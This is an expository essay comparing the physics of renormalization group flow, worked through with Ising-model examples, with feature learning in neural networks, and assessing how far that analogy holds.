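# Disanalogies between renormalization group flow and feature learning in neural networks

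## Renormalization and feature learning: the basic ideas

The renormalization group (RG) is a method in statistical physics for replacing a detailed description of a system with a coarser one, step by step, while tracking how the description's parameters change. Physicists gave it its present form around 1970 to explain phase transitions, such as the loss of magnetism in heated iron. Feature learning is the process by which a neural network learns to represent its inputs in ways that help with its task. An image classifier, for instance, starts from pixel values and develops internal quantities that track edges, textures and objects. Since 2013 physicists and machine-learning researchers have likened the two because both go in stages from many variables to fewer that seem more meaningful.

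How closely renormalization group (RG) flow resembles feature learning depends on how the terms are defined. The RG's definitions are unusually exact, and a simple model of a magnet can illustrate nearly all of them.

### One step of the renormalization group

In the Ising model, each site i of a lattice has a spin s_i of either +1 or −1. Two neighbouring spins have energy −J if they agree and +J if they disagree. At temperature T, the probability of a configuration is proportional to exp(K Σ s_i s_j), where the sum runs over neighbouring pairs, K = J/kT, and k is Boltzmann's constant. K is a coupling, a parameter that sets the strength of an interaction. When K is large, the temperature is low and neighbouring spins nearly always agree. When K = 0, the temperature is infinite and the spins are independent, each equally likely to be +1 or −1.

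An RG step has two parts, which Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) call coarse-graining and rescaling in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*. Coarse-graining replaces many variables with fewer summary variables. Kadanoff (2011) illustrates it in *Relating Theories via Renormalization* with 81 spins on a square lattice, cut into nine blocks of nine. Each block gets a single new spin that points the way most of its members point. The new spins sit three times as far apart as the old ones, so rescaling makes the new spacing the unit of length, and the blocks again form an ordinary square lattice. The last step is to find the new coupling K′ for which an Ising model of block spins gives the right probabilities.

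An RG step acts on a probability distribution over all configurations, whereas blurring a photograph, which is also coarse-graining, acts on one image. The step returns another distribution of the same general form, so it can be applied again. In his Nobel lecture, *The Renormalization Group and Critical Phenomena*, Wilson (1982) emphasizes that, in rescaled units, the transformation from one length scale to the next repeats in identical form many times. The flow is the path the couplings follow as the step is repeated.

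### The one-dimensional chain

For spins in a line, one can carry out the step exactly by summing over every second spin and keeping the rest, instead of taking majorities. Singh and Singh (2024), in *Real Space Renormalization Group for One-Dimensional Ising Chains*, show that three neighbouring spins, s₁, s₂ and s₃, are enough to find the answer. The middle spin enters the probability through the factor exp(K s₂(s₁ + s₃)). Summing this factor over s₂ = ±1 gives 2 cosh 2K if the outer spins agree and 2 if they disagree.

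The middle spin has gone, and the result depends only on whether s₁ and s₃ agree. A direct bond of strength K′ between them would have the same form, contributing A·exp(K′) for agreement and A·exp(−K′) for disagreement, where A is a constant that multiplies every configuration alike and so drops out of all probabilities. Matching the two cases gives

A·exp(K′) = 2 cosh 2K and A·exp(−K′) = 2.

Dividing the first equation by the second leaves exp(2K′) = cosh 2K, or K′ = ½ ln cosh 2K. Since tanh K′ equals (exp(2K′) − 1)/(exp(2K′) + 1), this becomes (cosh 2K − 1)/(cosh 2K + 1), which is the square of tanh K. So

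tanh K′ = (tanh K)².

No approximation has entered. The surviving spins have exactly the joint distribution they had before the step.

The formula also has a direct meaning. In a long chain, tanh K is the average product of two neighbouring spins, and (tanh K)^r is the average product of two spins r sites apart. Removing every second spin turns spins two sites apart into neighbours, so their correlation is the old one squared. Correlations fall off over a distance ξ = −1/ln(tanh K), the correlation length, and each step halves it when one measures it in the new spacing. Starting from K = 1:

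| Steps taken | Distance between surviving neighbours (original units) | tanh K | K | Correlation length (current units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.2 |

At the start, neighbouring spins agree about 88% of the time. After four steps, neighbouring surviving spins agree 50.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected if they were independent.

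A fixed point is a model that the step leaves unchanged. Here that requires tanh K to equal its own square, so tanh K is 0 or 1 and the only fixed points are K = 0 and K = ∞. The first describes complete disorder, the second a chain at zero temperature with all its spins aligned. Every finite K flows to 0, but slowly if the chain is cold. The MIT lecture notes *Position Space Renormalization Group* point out that K′ is approximately K − ½ ln 2 when K is large, a loss of about 0.35 per step. A chain that starts at K = 10 therefore needs about 26 steps to reach K = 1, when the surviving spins are about 67 million original sites apart. Such a chain looks ordered over long distances but is disordered over even longer ones. Because the same is true of every chain with finite K, the one-dimensional chain has no phase transition at any temperature above zero.

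### What two dimensions add

A chain of spins loses its order easily because a single broken bond can separate a long run of up spins from a long run of down spins, and breaking it takes an energy of 2J however long the runs are. On a square lattice, an island of down spins among up spins has broken bonds along its whole boundary, so large islands take a lot of energy and are rare at low temperature. Grouping the spins into blocks of side b then strengthens the coupling to roughly K′ = bK, because b bonds connect each pair of neighbouring blocks. The flow therefore moves toward K = ∞ in two dimensions, whereas in one dimension it moves away from K = ∞.

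K = 0 also still attracts the flow. Warm lattices flow to complete disorder and cold ones to complete order, but at a critical coupling between them the flow can reach neither end. For the square lattice, this coupling is K_c = ½ ln(1 + √2), about 0.44, or a temperature of 2.269 in units of J/k. Physicists expect the flow from K_c to lead to a third fixed point, called nontrivial because its couplings are neither zero nor infinite.

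An RG step divides the correlation length by b, and a fixed point by definition does not change, so the correlation length there is either zero or infinite. At the nontrivial fixed point it is infinite, and the spins still fluctuate. Patches of up spins contain patches of down spins, which contain smaller patches of up spins, with no typical size. The system is self-similar, meaning that after rescaling it looks statistically the same at every scale. Wilson's example is water at its critical pressure of 218 atmospheres. Drops of liquid and bubbles of steam intermingle at all sizes from the visible down to the atomic, and the fluid turns milky because those near a micron across scatter light.

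The exact calculation does not carry over to two dimensions. Summing over a spin on the square lattice couples its four neighbours to one another, including pairs that had no bond before. In lecture notes from SLAC, the accelerator laboratory at Stanford, summing over half the sites produces an Ising model with new interactions on a square lattice whose spacing is larger by √2. Each further step adds more interactions. Kadanoff credits Wilson with the solution, which was to include from the start every coupling that the model's symmetries allow. Each step then maps one long list of couplings to another, so the flow moves through a space with many dimensions. In practice one has to shorten the list. One such approximation, in notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, keeps three couplings and finds a nontrivial fixed point, with a single direction along which the flow moves away from it.

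Rigorous results came late and are still partial. Arz (2026), in *Cluster Representation of Renormalization Group Transformations and a Rigorous Proof for Convergence*, studied the reasonable ways of replacing a two-by-two block with one spin. The new spin matches a unanimous block, is decided by a coin toss in a tie, and goes against a three-to-one majority with probability α, the only free parameter. For α between 0 and ¼, Arz proved that the flow goes to K = 0 from any coupling below K_c and to K = ∞ from any coupling above it, as physicists expect. For α between ¼ and ½, the flow goes to K = 0 from every finite starting coupling, including those of a strongly magnetized lattice, because the rule adds more randomness at each step than the grouping removes. It is still unknown what happens exactly at K_c when α is below ¼. Van Enter, Fernández and Sokal also established for several examples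 that, in part of the cold region, one step can produce a distribution that no well-behaved set of couplings describes.

So even for the best-understood model in the field, repeated coarse-graining gives the textbook flow only if the coarse-graining rule suits the system. This matters when the coarse-graining step is a layer of a neural network.

### Relevant, irrelevant and marginal

Near a fixed point the flow becomes simple. Start a small distance δ away from it, and to a first approximation one step multiplies that distance by a constant. With many couplings the same holds for suitable combinations of them. The constant has to be a power of the scale factor b, for a reason that Nelson and Fisher (1975), in *Soluble Renormalization Groups and Scaling Fields for Low-Dimensional Ising Systems*, trace to the repetition itself: two steps with factor b amount to one step with factor b², so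 the multipliers must combine in the same way. Hence

δ′ = b^y δ.

If y is positive, the departure grows with each step, and physicists call it relevant. If y is negative, the departure shrinks, and they call it irrelevant. If y is zero, they call it marginal, and determining whether it grows or shrinks requires going beyond the first approximation.

In the chain, the coupling is relevant at the K = ∞ fixed point, although Singh and Singh give it a multiplier of 1, which would make it marginal. Their multiplier is the derivative of K′ with respect to K, which tends to 1 near the fixed point. But K still falls by 0.35 at every step there, and it cannot be used to measure the distance from infinity. MIT's notes instead use exp(−K), which is small near the fixed point and grows by a factor of √2 when b = 2, so y = ½. A weak magnetic field doubles at each step, so it is also relevant, with y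 = 1.

At the critical point of the two-dimensional model, temperature and magnetic field are again relevant, with exact values of y equal to 1 and 1.875. These are the quantities an experimenter has to tune in order to reach the critical point at all. The fine details of the interaction between spins are irrelevant and fade as the scale grows. (Approximations can do badly here. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes obtain 1.053 for the first number at second order, an agreement they put down to probable accident, and 1.37 for the second at a cruder order.)

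"Relevant" in this sense describes growth under a particular step near a particular fixed point, which has nothing to do with usefulness. In machine learning, the word is more naturally used for task relevance, and a feature is task-relevant if it carries information about what the network has to predict. Much of the appeal of the comparison comes from treating the first meaning as if it were the second.

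The numbers y can be measured, so the theory can be tested. Suppose the temperature differs from its critical value by a small fraction t. Each step multiplies t by b^y and divides the correlation length by b. Repeating this until t is of order one shows that the original correlation length is proportional to t^(−1/y). This power gives the critical exponent for the correlation length, ν = 1/y, which is 1 in the two-dimensional Ising model and about ⅔ for real three-dimensional magnets. Systems that flow to the same fixed point form a universality class, and they share all such exponents as well as their long-range correlation functions. The three-dimensional Ising model, magnets with a single preferred axis and the liquid–gas transition belong to one class, as Kadanoff notes, although a magnet and a boiling fluid have almost nothing in common at the atomic level.

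### Layers, representations and training

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, built from small units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its incoming signals and fires according to how that sum compares with a threshold (Roberts and Yaida, 2021, *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*). Neurons that work in parallel form a layer, and a deep network passes its input through several layers in sequence. A layer's representation of an input is the list of numbers its neurons produce for that input.

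In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) name four ingredients of a learning system: an architecture, a dataset, an objective that scores performance, and a learning rule. The rule is usually some form of gradient descent. The parameters start at random values, and each update moves them a little in the direction that lowers the objective. Researchers can record every weight and activation, a level of detail that physicists cannot get from a magnet.

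Training is supervised when each example comes with the right answer and unsupervised when it does not. *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?* (de Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and Cheng, 2020) used both on the same data, 20,000 configurations of a simulated ten-by-ten Ising lattice at each of 60 temperatures. The unsupervised model was a restricted Boltzmann machine, which has one visible layer (here 100 units, one per spin) and one hidden layer (here 81 units), with connections only between the two. Training used only the spin configurations and adjusted the machine's weights until the patterns it generated had roughly the same statistics as the data. The supervised network was also given the temperature of each configuration, and learned to predict the temperature of configurations it had not seen. The Boltzmann machine's objective concerns the whole distribution of spins, as the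 RG does, while the supervised network's objective concerns only the temperature, so that network may discard anything that does not help to predict it.

To say how much a representation has kept, one needs a measure, and the usual choice is mutual information: the number of bits that one variable carries about another. For variables X and Y with joint distribution p(x, y), it is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ].

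Mutual information is zero exactly when two variables are independent. In the Ising chain at K = 1, two neighbouring spins share about 0.47 bits. After one, two and three RG steps, the surviving neighbours share 0.26, 0.08 and 0.01 bits, which is the flow to K = 0 measured in bits. Processing cannot create mutual information, so if a layer computes its representation from the input alone, the representation carries at most as much information about the right answer as the input did. The same holds for block spins, so a loss of information from layer to layer is not, on its own, evidence that a network is doing renormalization.

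### Kernels, infinite width and two ways to train

A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that gives the similarity of two inputs. The simplest is the inner product of the raw inputs. Another is the inner product of a layer's representations of those inputs, which gives their similarity at that layer.

Another kernel governs training. The neural tangent kernel multiplies the gradient of the network's output at x, taken with respect to all the parameters, by the same gradient at x′. It measures how much an update that corrects the output at x will also move the output at x′. Suppose that this kernel stays constant during training, that the objective is squared error and that the steps are small. Then the list of errors e on the training examples obeys a linear equation,

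de/dt = −Θe,

where Θ is the table of kernel values for all pairs of training inputs. A linear equation of this kind splits into independent pieces. Each eigenmode of Θ is a pattern of outputs across the inputs, and the error along it decays as exp(−λt), where λ is its eigenvalue. The network learns a pattern with ten times the eigenvalue ten times as fast. The eigenmodes are thus the functions the network can learn, ranked by ease.

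Theorists learned when the kernel stays constant by studying networks with infinitely wide layers. Each neuron adds up signals from very many neurons in the previous layer, each multiplied by its own random weight. To keep the sum from exploding or vanishing, the typical weight has to shrink as one over the square root of the width. The central limit theorem then makes the sum Gaussian. Before training, the network's outputs on any set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution, and a random function with this property is called a Gaussian process. Its mean is zero under the usual initialization, so a single kernel, the covariance between outputs at x and x′, describes it completely. Many theorists use this solvable limit as a reference point and then work out the corrections for finite width.

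Simon and colleagues recount the surprising finding that when a network is trained in this limit, its weights and hidden representations change only negligibly, yet these tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. In this regime, called the lazy regime, the tangent kernel keeps its initial value and the linear equation above is exact. Researchers disagree about what feature learning is, but they agree that it at least requires a layer's activations on a given input to change during training, which does not happen in the lazy limit.

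Shrinking the final layer's weights further, so that they scale as one over the width, forces the earlier weights to move to compensate. In this rich regime, the representations adapt to the data even at infinite width. Finite networks show the same contrast, as in an experiment by Chizat and colleagues that Simon and colleagues reproduce. A student network with 200 hidden neurons learns to imitate a teacher with three, on two-dimensional inputs, and only a multiplier on the student's output varies. With a multiplier of 0.1, the student's weights grow a great deal and cluster around the teacher's three directions. With a multiplier of 30, a slight shift of the weights is enough to correct the output, so the loss falls while the weights hardly move. Simon and colleagues compare the small weight changes to metal that springs back after a light load, and the large ones to metal that bends permanently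 under a heavy load.

Lazy networks matter in practice as well as in theory, since there is evidence that the fine-tuning of language models runs close to this regime. They also tend to need more data than rich networks when the target has structure that a rich network can find. The distinction is important for the comparison with the RG because a description that resembles renormalization but applies only to random or lazy networks may be correct and useful without yet describing feature learning.

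### Why the comparison attracts

Both procedures reduce many variables to a few in stages, and both seem to keep what matters. The RG also explains why this should work, whereas deep learning has no such explanation. Almost all the couplings of a typical physical theory are irrelevant, so a few numbers determine its large-scale behaviour, however complicated the small scales are. De Mello Koch and colleagues say that a key motivation for their study is the hope that deep learning has the same simplicity. A few years earlier, in 2014, Mehta and Schwab had made the stronger proposal that each layer of a deep network performs one RG step. If something like this were true, one could separate the features and weights that matter from those whose influence fades, and perhaps explain why very different networks end up behaving alike. Greenspan and colleagues, who want to use this framework to build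 tools for inspecting networks, are more cautious. They expect it to suggest good questions, but they do not claim that modern networks are renormalizable in the strict sense.

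## What exactly is being compared

Researchers have compared neural networks to the RG in at least three ways, which differ in what they treat as scale: the depth of a layer, the time spent in training, or how easily the network learns a given pattern.

### Three claims with one name

The best-known version of the comparison concerns depth and treats each layer as performing one RG step. *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning* (Mehta and Schwab, 2014) proposed this for stacks of restricted Boltzmann machines. *Rank Collapse, Fixed Points, and the Renormalization Group Structure of MLP Residual Networks* (Martin, 2026) proposes it for a plain stack of layers that each add a correction to their input. The network is trained to fill in missing symbols in artificial sequences. Martin complains that earlier work drew only qualitative analogies, and that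 nobody had defined a measurable quantity in the network's forward pass and checked whether it behaves as RG theory predicts.

Gong and Xia (2026), in *Interpreting FCDNNs via RG on Exponential Family*, instead compare the RG to training. Their networks are fully connected (every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next), and their data come from an exponential family, a broad class of distributions that includes the Gaussian. They prove that once training reaches the optimal weights, the parameters describing the feature layer's output equal the fixed points that the RG gives for the parameters of the input data. From this they conclude that training is equivalent to an RG calculation on such data. *Interpreting Deep Learning by Establishing a Rigorous Corresponding Relationship with Renormalization Group* (2022) had made a similar argument for the one-dimensional Ising chain.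 There, training drives the coupling between neighbouring outputs to 0, and the RG does the same to the coupling of any chain with finite K.

However, two processes can reach the same endpoint by different paths. Outputs can become independent in many ways, and a training step changes the weights but not the number of neurons, so nothing in it corresponds to summing over every second spin.

In the remaining version, *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (2025) treats the outputs of trained networks as the fluctuating quantity and renormalizes their distribution mode by mode.

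| Version | What plays the part of scale | What one step changes |
|---|---|---|
| Each layer is an RG step | Depth | The distribution of activations |
| Training is a flow | Training time | The weights, and through them the representations |
| Output modes can be renormalized | How easily the network learns a mode | The set of modes still in the description |

Evidence for one version of the analogy is rarely evidence for another. For example, something RG-like could happen across the layers of a lazy network even though its representations barely change during training, so there would be no flow over training to compare with RG.

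### A checklist

For any of these claims to hold literally, six things have to be in place. The Ising chain has them all.

1. A space of models. For the chain, this is the set of couplings K from 0 to ∞.
2. A map from that space to itself. Summing over every second spin turns one value of K into another.
3. A rescaling after each step.
4. A stated criterion for what the step preserves. In the chain it is the joint distribution of the surviving spins.
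5. A fixed point. The chain has two, at K = 0 and K = ∞.
6. A linearization around the fixed point that sorts small departures into relevant and irrelevant ones.

*Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin and Tegmark, 2016) uses a shorter working definition: a set of random variables, a coarse-graining operation, and the requirement that the energy function keep its form while its parameters change. This gives a space of models and a map from that space to itself. The definition leaves out the fixed point and the linearization around it, which are needed to define the exponents and to explain why fine details fade.

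Others use the word more loosely. Greenspan and colleagues call "RG" a useful convention when speaking of networks, but say they are not asserting any group-like structure, the property by which two steps combine into one larger step. This usage is harmless as long as nobody applies conclusions from RG that depend on that structure.

### How much a disanalogy refutes

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse divided the features of an analogy into three groups. The positive analogy is what the two things share, the negative analogy is what they do not share, and the neutral analogy is what is not yet known to be either. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scientists use a model with strong positive analogies to investigate its neutral ones. The encyclopedia's example is Bohr's model of the atom, which worked for hydrogen. Scientists did not yet know whether it would work for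 atoms with more than one electron, and it turned out to fail for those while remaining successful for hydrogen.

The importance of a disanalogy therefore depends on the claim. A single counterexample refutes a claim of identity, since if layers are RG steps, they must have every property that RG steps have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* notes that arguments by analogy generally give their conclusions only some degree of support. A disanalogy weakens such an argument when the conclusion depends on the missing feature. For example, the argument that a network ignores small changes to an image because irrelevant couplings shrink under the RG requires a fixed point and a linearization, and it fails if the network has neither. The observation that units in deeper layers respond to larger patches of the image doesn't depend on either.

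*Pointwise Complexity for Gaussian Fields* (2026) pairs a layer's index with the level of an RG calculation, and the limit on how far later layers can amplify a change with the stability of later RG steps. It also notes that the analogy is limited, because an RG step integrates out short-distance variables and rewrites the distribution of the rest as a new effective energy function, whereas an ordinary layer only computes its outputs from its inputs.

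### An identity that holds too easily

Mehta and Schwab claimed an exact mapping, so the stricter standard applies to them. They started from a method that Kadanoff devised for systems in which the sum over spins is too hard to do exactly. Write the probability of a configuration v of the original, visible spins as proportional to exp(−H(v)), where H is the energy function. Kadanoff's variational RG adds a smaller set of hidden spins h and a function T(v, h), with adjustable parameters, that couples them to the visible ones. Summing over the visible spins leaves an energy function for the hidden spins alone:

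exp(−H_RG(h)) = Σ_v exp(T(v, h) − H(v)).

A restricted Boltzmann machine also has visible and hidden spins, with a joint probability proportional to exp(−E(v, h)). Mehta and Schwab set

T(v, h) = −E(v, h) + H(v).

H(v) then cancels, and the coarse-grained spins of the RG have the same energy function as the hidden units of the machine.

This is correct, but as Mehta and Schwab note, the correspondence does not depend on the form of the energy E and holds for every Boltzmann machine. It holds even for an untrained machine with random weights, because T can be chosen to fit any E. To be informative about learning, the mapping needs some further condition on T.

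Lin and Tegmark took that condition to mean preserving the free energy, −ln Σ exp(−H), where the sum runs over all configurations. This was a reasonable reading, since the 2014 paper describes choosing T's parameters to make the free energies of the visible and hidden systems as close as possible. They objected that the free energy is a single number and cannot determine a whole distribution. For example, a system whose two states have weights 1 and 3 has the same free energy, −ln 4, as one with weights 2 and 2, but its probabilities are ¼ and ¾ rather than ½ and ½. Their counterexample extends this to any number of spins. It adds an arbitrary term to the energy of the visible spins, attaches independent hidden spins, and adjusts a constant to keep the free energy unchanged, even though the distribution of the visible spins changes.

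Schwab and Mehta (2016), in *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"*, replied that they agreed about the free energy and had never claimed otherwise. Kadanoff and his collaborators had made the same point in 1976. What the mapping relies on is a trace condition,

Σ_h exp(T(v, h)) = 1 for every v.

This condition must hold for each visible configuration separately, so N spins give 2^N requirements. It implies that the free energies are equal, but the converse is false. The counterexample violates it because the term that Lin and Tegmark added varies with v. Schwab and Mehta conceded that their 2014 paper had presented the two conditions as equivalent, and called this a typo.

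They are right about the counterexample. Once the constant in E is fixed, the trace condition holds exactly when the machine reproduces the distribution of the data, and exp(T) is then the probability of h given v. But any rule for producing hidden spins from visible ones has probabilities that add up to 1, so even a rule that ignores the visible spins and tosses a coin for each hidden one satisfies the condition.

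De Mello Koch and colleagues demonstrated this weakness with an explicit construction. They start with a joint distribution that satisfies the equations and multiply its marginal distributions of v and h. The product satisfies the same equations, and also meets the trace condition if the original did. But its hidden spins are uncorrelated with its visible spins, so it cannot be coarse-graining anything. They conclude that the 2014 argument shows only that some aspects of what the machine learns are consistent with the structure of an RG transformation.

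A restricted Boltzmann machine can satisfy the trace condition exactly on Ising data without coarse-graining. Its visible units have no direct connections, so any correlation between them has to pass through the hidden units, but the hidden units need not be fewer than the visible ones. Summing over a spin attached to two others leaves a direct bond between them, as in the one-dimensional chain, so placing one hidden unit on each bond reproduces any Ising model with positive couplings exactly. On a square lattice, the resulting machine has two hidden units for every visible one, which triples the total number of variables.

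In practice the condition holds only approximately, and the two methods then differ. Mehta and Schwab acknowledge that Kadanoff's scheme minimizes a difference in free energy, whereas machine learning minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between the model's distribution and the data's. The derivation also covers only one step and contains no rescaling, fixed point or linearization.

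### What trained machines do with a magnet

The numerical evidence is more interesting than the equations. Mehta and Schwab trained a stack of machines with layers of 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units on configurations of a 40-by-40 Ising lattice slightly above its critical temperature. The design gave the machines no information about which spins were neighbours, yet after training each hidden unit depended on a compact block of spins, and the blocks grew from layer to layer. Mehta and Schwab had imposed the small number of connections themselves, by adding a penalty that pushes most weights to zero to rule out all-to-all connections, but the compactness of the blocks came from training.

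De Mello Koch and colleagues made this picture measurable by computing the correlation between each hidden unit and every visible spin. In an ordinary RG step that averages two-by-two blocks, each hidden spin produces one bright patch at its own position on the lattice. They trained a stack with layers of 1,024, 256 and 64 units, and a single machine that went directly from 1,024 units to 64, both on 30,000 near-critical configurations of a 32-by-32 lattice. Both produced bright patches. The patches are good evidence of local averaging, but they cannot show that the stack was taking successive RG steps, because the single machine produced them without an intermediate layer. On a larger lattice, some hidden units also had several patches, which block averaging never produces.

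A finer test used the machine with 100 visible and 81 hidden units, starting from a configuration and repeatedly computing the hidden units from the visible ones, then the visible units from the hidden ones. Earlier researchers had noticed that this procedure drives configurations toward the critical temperature wherever they start, whereas RG flow moves away from it. The number of spins also stays at 100 throughout, so the procedure is not an RG flow, but its output can still be compared with a critical magnet to see how closely they match.

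At the critical point, the correlation between a suitable quantity's values at two points a distance r apart falls as r^(−2Δ). In theory, Δ is exactly 1/8 for the spin and 1 for the energy of a spin's bonds with its neighbours. (In two dimensions Δ is 2 − y, where y is the growth exponent.) The machine's patterns just below and just above the critical temperature gave estimates for the spin on either side of 1/8, as expected. The estimates for the bond energy never converged, although standard simulations on a lattice of the same size gave 1.02. Spin correlations fall off slowly and mostly reflect large scales, while energy correlations fall off fast and reflect short ones. The machine's patterns therefore matched the critical magnet at the largest scales but not at shorter ones.

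De Mello Koch and colleagues also used a separate network to estimate the temperature after each layer. They expected it to roughly double with each RG step, and three rounds of block averaging on a 64-by-64 lattice gave about 2.3, 4.8 and 11. In a stack of three Boltzmann machines, the estimate for inputs at temperatures of 2 and 2.269 instead jumped to a high value early in the stack and then stayed there. For inputs at 2.7, it was lower after the third machine than after the second.

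The expected doubling is a loose rule, because near the critical point the difference from the critical temperature doubles, and a lattice exactly at that temperature should stay there. But the mismatch does not depend on this rule. A lattice at temperature 2 is below the critical point, so a proper RG step should make it colder, and the stack made it hotter.

All of this concerns one model. De Mello Koch and colleagues say they cannot draw general conclusions from it, and that with other kinds of data it may not even be clear which variables count as neighbours.

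### A flow equation with no data in it

The checklist is also useful when a paper supplies its own flow equation. Liaw (2025), in *A Renormalization Group Framework for Scale-Invariant Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, a student abstract at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, gives each layer a scale s and an activation function σ_s that satisfies σ_s(λx) = λ^α σ_λs(x) for some positive α. Requiring the layers to behave consistently when s changes leads Liaw to a flow for the weights W and the biases b, the constants that a layer adds to its output:

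dW/d(ln s) = (α − 1)W and db/d(ln s) = −αb.

The space of models here is the set of all weights and biases, and the step maps this space to itself. The step removes no variables. It only rescales the numbers in the input, which for an image means changing its contrast, whereas an RG step changes the spacing of the lattice.

Liaw identifies fixed points with scale-invariant features. The flow of the weights vanishes only if W = 0 or α = 1, and the flow of the biases vanishes only if b = 0. Unless α = 1, the only fixed point is a network that outputs zero for every input. The flow equations are already linear and multiply every weight by the same factor, so linearizing them cannot separate the weights that matter from the rest. Neither the data nor the task appears in the equations.

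Data enter only through a proposed training rule, which combines ordinary gradient descent with a small step against the flow. For α above 1, the extra step shrinks all weights in proportion to their size, as in standard weight decay, but pushes the biases away from their fixed point at zero. Liaw argues in outline that under suitable conditions this training reaches a fixed point while minimizing the loss, and leaves simulations to future work. For α other than 1, this result would require the all-zero network to be a minimum of the loss.

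At α = 1 the opposite problem arises, because every choice of weights is a fixed point when the biases are zero. The common ReLU activation, which passes positive signals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, has α = 1. A ReLU network with random initial weights and no biases is therefore at a fixed point before it has learned any features.

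## What is kept: large-scale structure or what predicts the answer

An RG step keeps what is "relevant" in the sense of growing under rescaling, while a network layer keeps what is relevant in the sense of carrying information about the answer. Lin and Tegmark pair the two in a short dictionary of terms, matching "relevant operator" with "feature" and "irrelevant operator" with "noise". An operator here is the function of the spins that a coupling multiplies in the energy. A magnetic field, for instance, multiplies the sum of all the spins. Every coupling therefore has an operator that one can compute from a single configuration, as one can with a feature.

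Statistics has an exact term for keeping everything that matters to an answer. Let x be the data and y the quantity to predict. A function T(x) is a sufficient statistic for y if

P(y | x) = P(y | T(x)),

so that anyone who knows T(x) can predict y as well as someone who knows all of x. In terms of mutual information, T(x) carries as many bits about y as x does. A sufficient statistic is minimal if one can compute it from every other sufficient statistic, which means that it has discarded all that can safely go. The definition does not mention length or scale.

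### A label that averaging destroys

In a simple example, label A always produces the four spins + − + − and label B always produces − + − +. The labels are equally likely, so the string carries one bit about the label. Coarse-graining by averaging neighbouring pairs loses this bit, because each pair contains one + and one −, so both strings become (0, 0). A majority rule that settles ties by a coin toss also loses it. The filter (1, −1)/2, which takes half the difference between the two spins in a pair, keeps the bit because it turns the first string into (1, 1) and the second into (−1, −1).

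The pair averages still carry no information about the label when the spins are noisy. If each spin flips independently with probability 0.1, the average of a pair is 0 with probability 0.82, and +1 or −1 with probability 0.09 each, whether the label is A or B. The minimal sufficient statistic is the alternating sum M = s₁ − s₂ + s₃ − s₄, since the log of the odds in favour of A is M ln 9.

Gradient descent finds this filter in its first update. If the output is a weighted sum of the four spins, trained from zero weights with squared error on targets of +1 for A and −1 for B, the first update is proportional to the average of target times input, which is (1, −1, 1, −1). If the two labels had produced + + + + and − − − − instead, the same rule would have given (1, 1, 1, 1), which is block averaging, so which of the two filters the network learns depends on the labels.

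A physicist would object that plain averaging is the wrong RG step for such a system. In an antiferromagnet, where K is negative and neighbouring spins tend to have opposite signs, the standard choice is a staggered block variable, which flips the sign of every second spin before averaging. The alternating strings become uniform, so averaging preserves the label. Some RG steps preserve it without the sign flips. For example, keeping every second spin turns + − + − into + + and − + − + into − −. This is consistent with the exact result for the chain, where this step squares tanh K and so turns an antiferromagnet with K = −1 into a ferromagnet with K = 0.66.

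The reply is correct, and it shows that the RG is not tied to plain averaging. But it also relies on someone choosing the block variable to suit the pattern they want to follow. For a magnet, the physicist can infer that pattern from the interactions, but a label may have nothing to do with them. If the spins form a ferromagnet and the label depends on a faint alternating component, a physicist would choose the average, even though predicting the label requires the difference between neighboring spins.

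### The RG as supervised learning

Lin and Tegmark go further, arguing from this dependence on a choice that the usual RG procedures amount to feature extraction for supervised learning, with the system's large-scale properties as the target, and have little to do with unsupervised pattern-finding. Their example is a liquid described by the positions and momenta of all its particles, where the task is to predict whether Alice will burn her finger on touching it. The temperature is very nearly a sufficient statistic for this task, and a coarse description is enough to find it. But the coarse description would not be natural if nobody had specified that the question concerned large-scale behaviour.

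A toy model of images makes the argument quantitative. Describe an image by its brightness φ(r) at each point r of the plane, and let the probability of an image be proportional to exp(−H), with

H = ∫ [c₀ φ² + c₁ (∇φ)² + c₂ (∇²φ)² + …] d²r.

Each list of coefficients c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on defines a class of images, and the task is to tell the classes apart. The c₀ term penalizes brightness that departs from zero, and the later terms penalize increasingly fine variation. Now replace each block of b × b pixels by its average and take the new spacing as the unit of length. An area measured in the new units is smaller by b², which puts a factor b² in front of the integral. Each derivative brings a factor 1/b, and the term numbered i contains 2i of them once squared. Hence

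c_i′ = b^(2−2i) c_i.

With b = 2, c₀ quadruples at each step, c₁ stays the same, c₂ falls to a quarter and c₃ to a sixteenth. After three steps c₂ is down to 1/64 of its original value. A small network that looks only at the coarse image can therefore separate classes that differ in c₀ or c₁. (Lin and Tegmark call both of these relevant, although c₁ is strictly speaking marginal.)

In this model the label is a list of couplings, so the two kinds of relevance can be compared directly. They agree only if the classes differ in coefficients that are relevant under the renormalization group. Two fabrics whose weaves differ only in c₂ become harder to tell apart with every step. The same is true of the alternating strings, where the label acts as the sign of a staggered field, a coupling that multiplies M. Averaging pairs removes this coupling in a single step.

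Lin and Tegmark also give an argument for stage-by-stage processing that does not involve length. They assume that the data arise through a chain of random steps, each depending only on the one before. In their simplified example of an image classifier, one bit decides between cat and dog, further steps fix the animal's colouring and posture, and later ones render the picture, shift it and add a background. They prove that one can compute the minimal sufficient statistics by undoing the chain one step at a time. Cosmologists do this with data from the Planck satellite, reducing about 10¹² measured numbers to 10⁹, 10⁸, 10⁴ and finally about ten cosmological parameters. A classifier that undoes the cat-or-dog chain has to discard the background early, even though the background may well be the largest thing in the picture.

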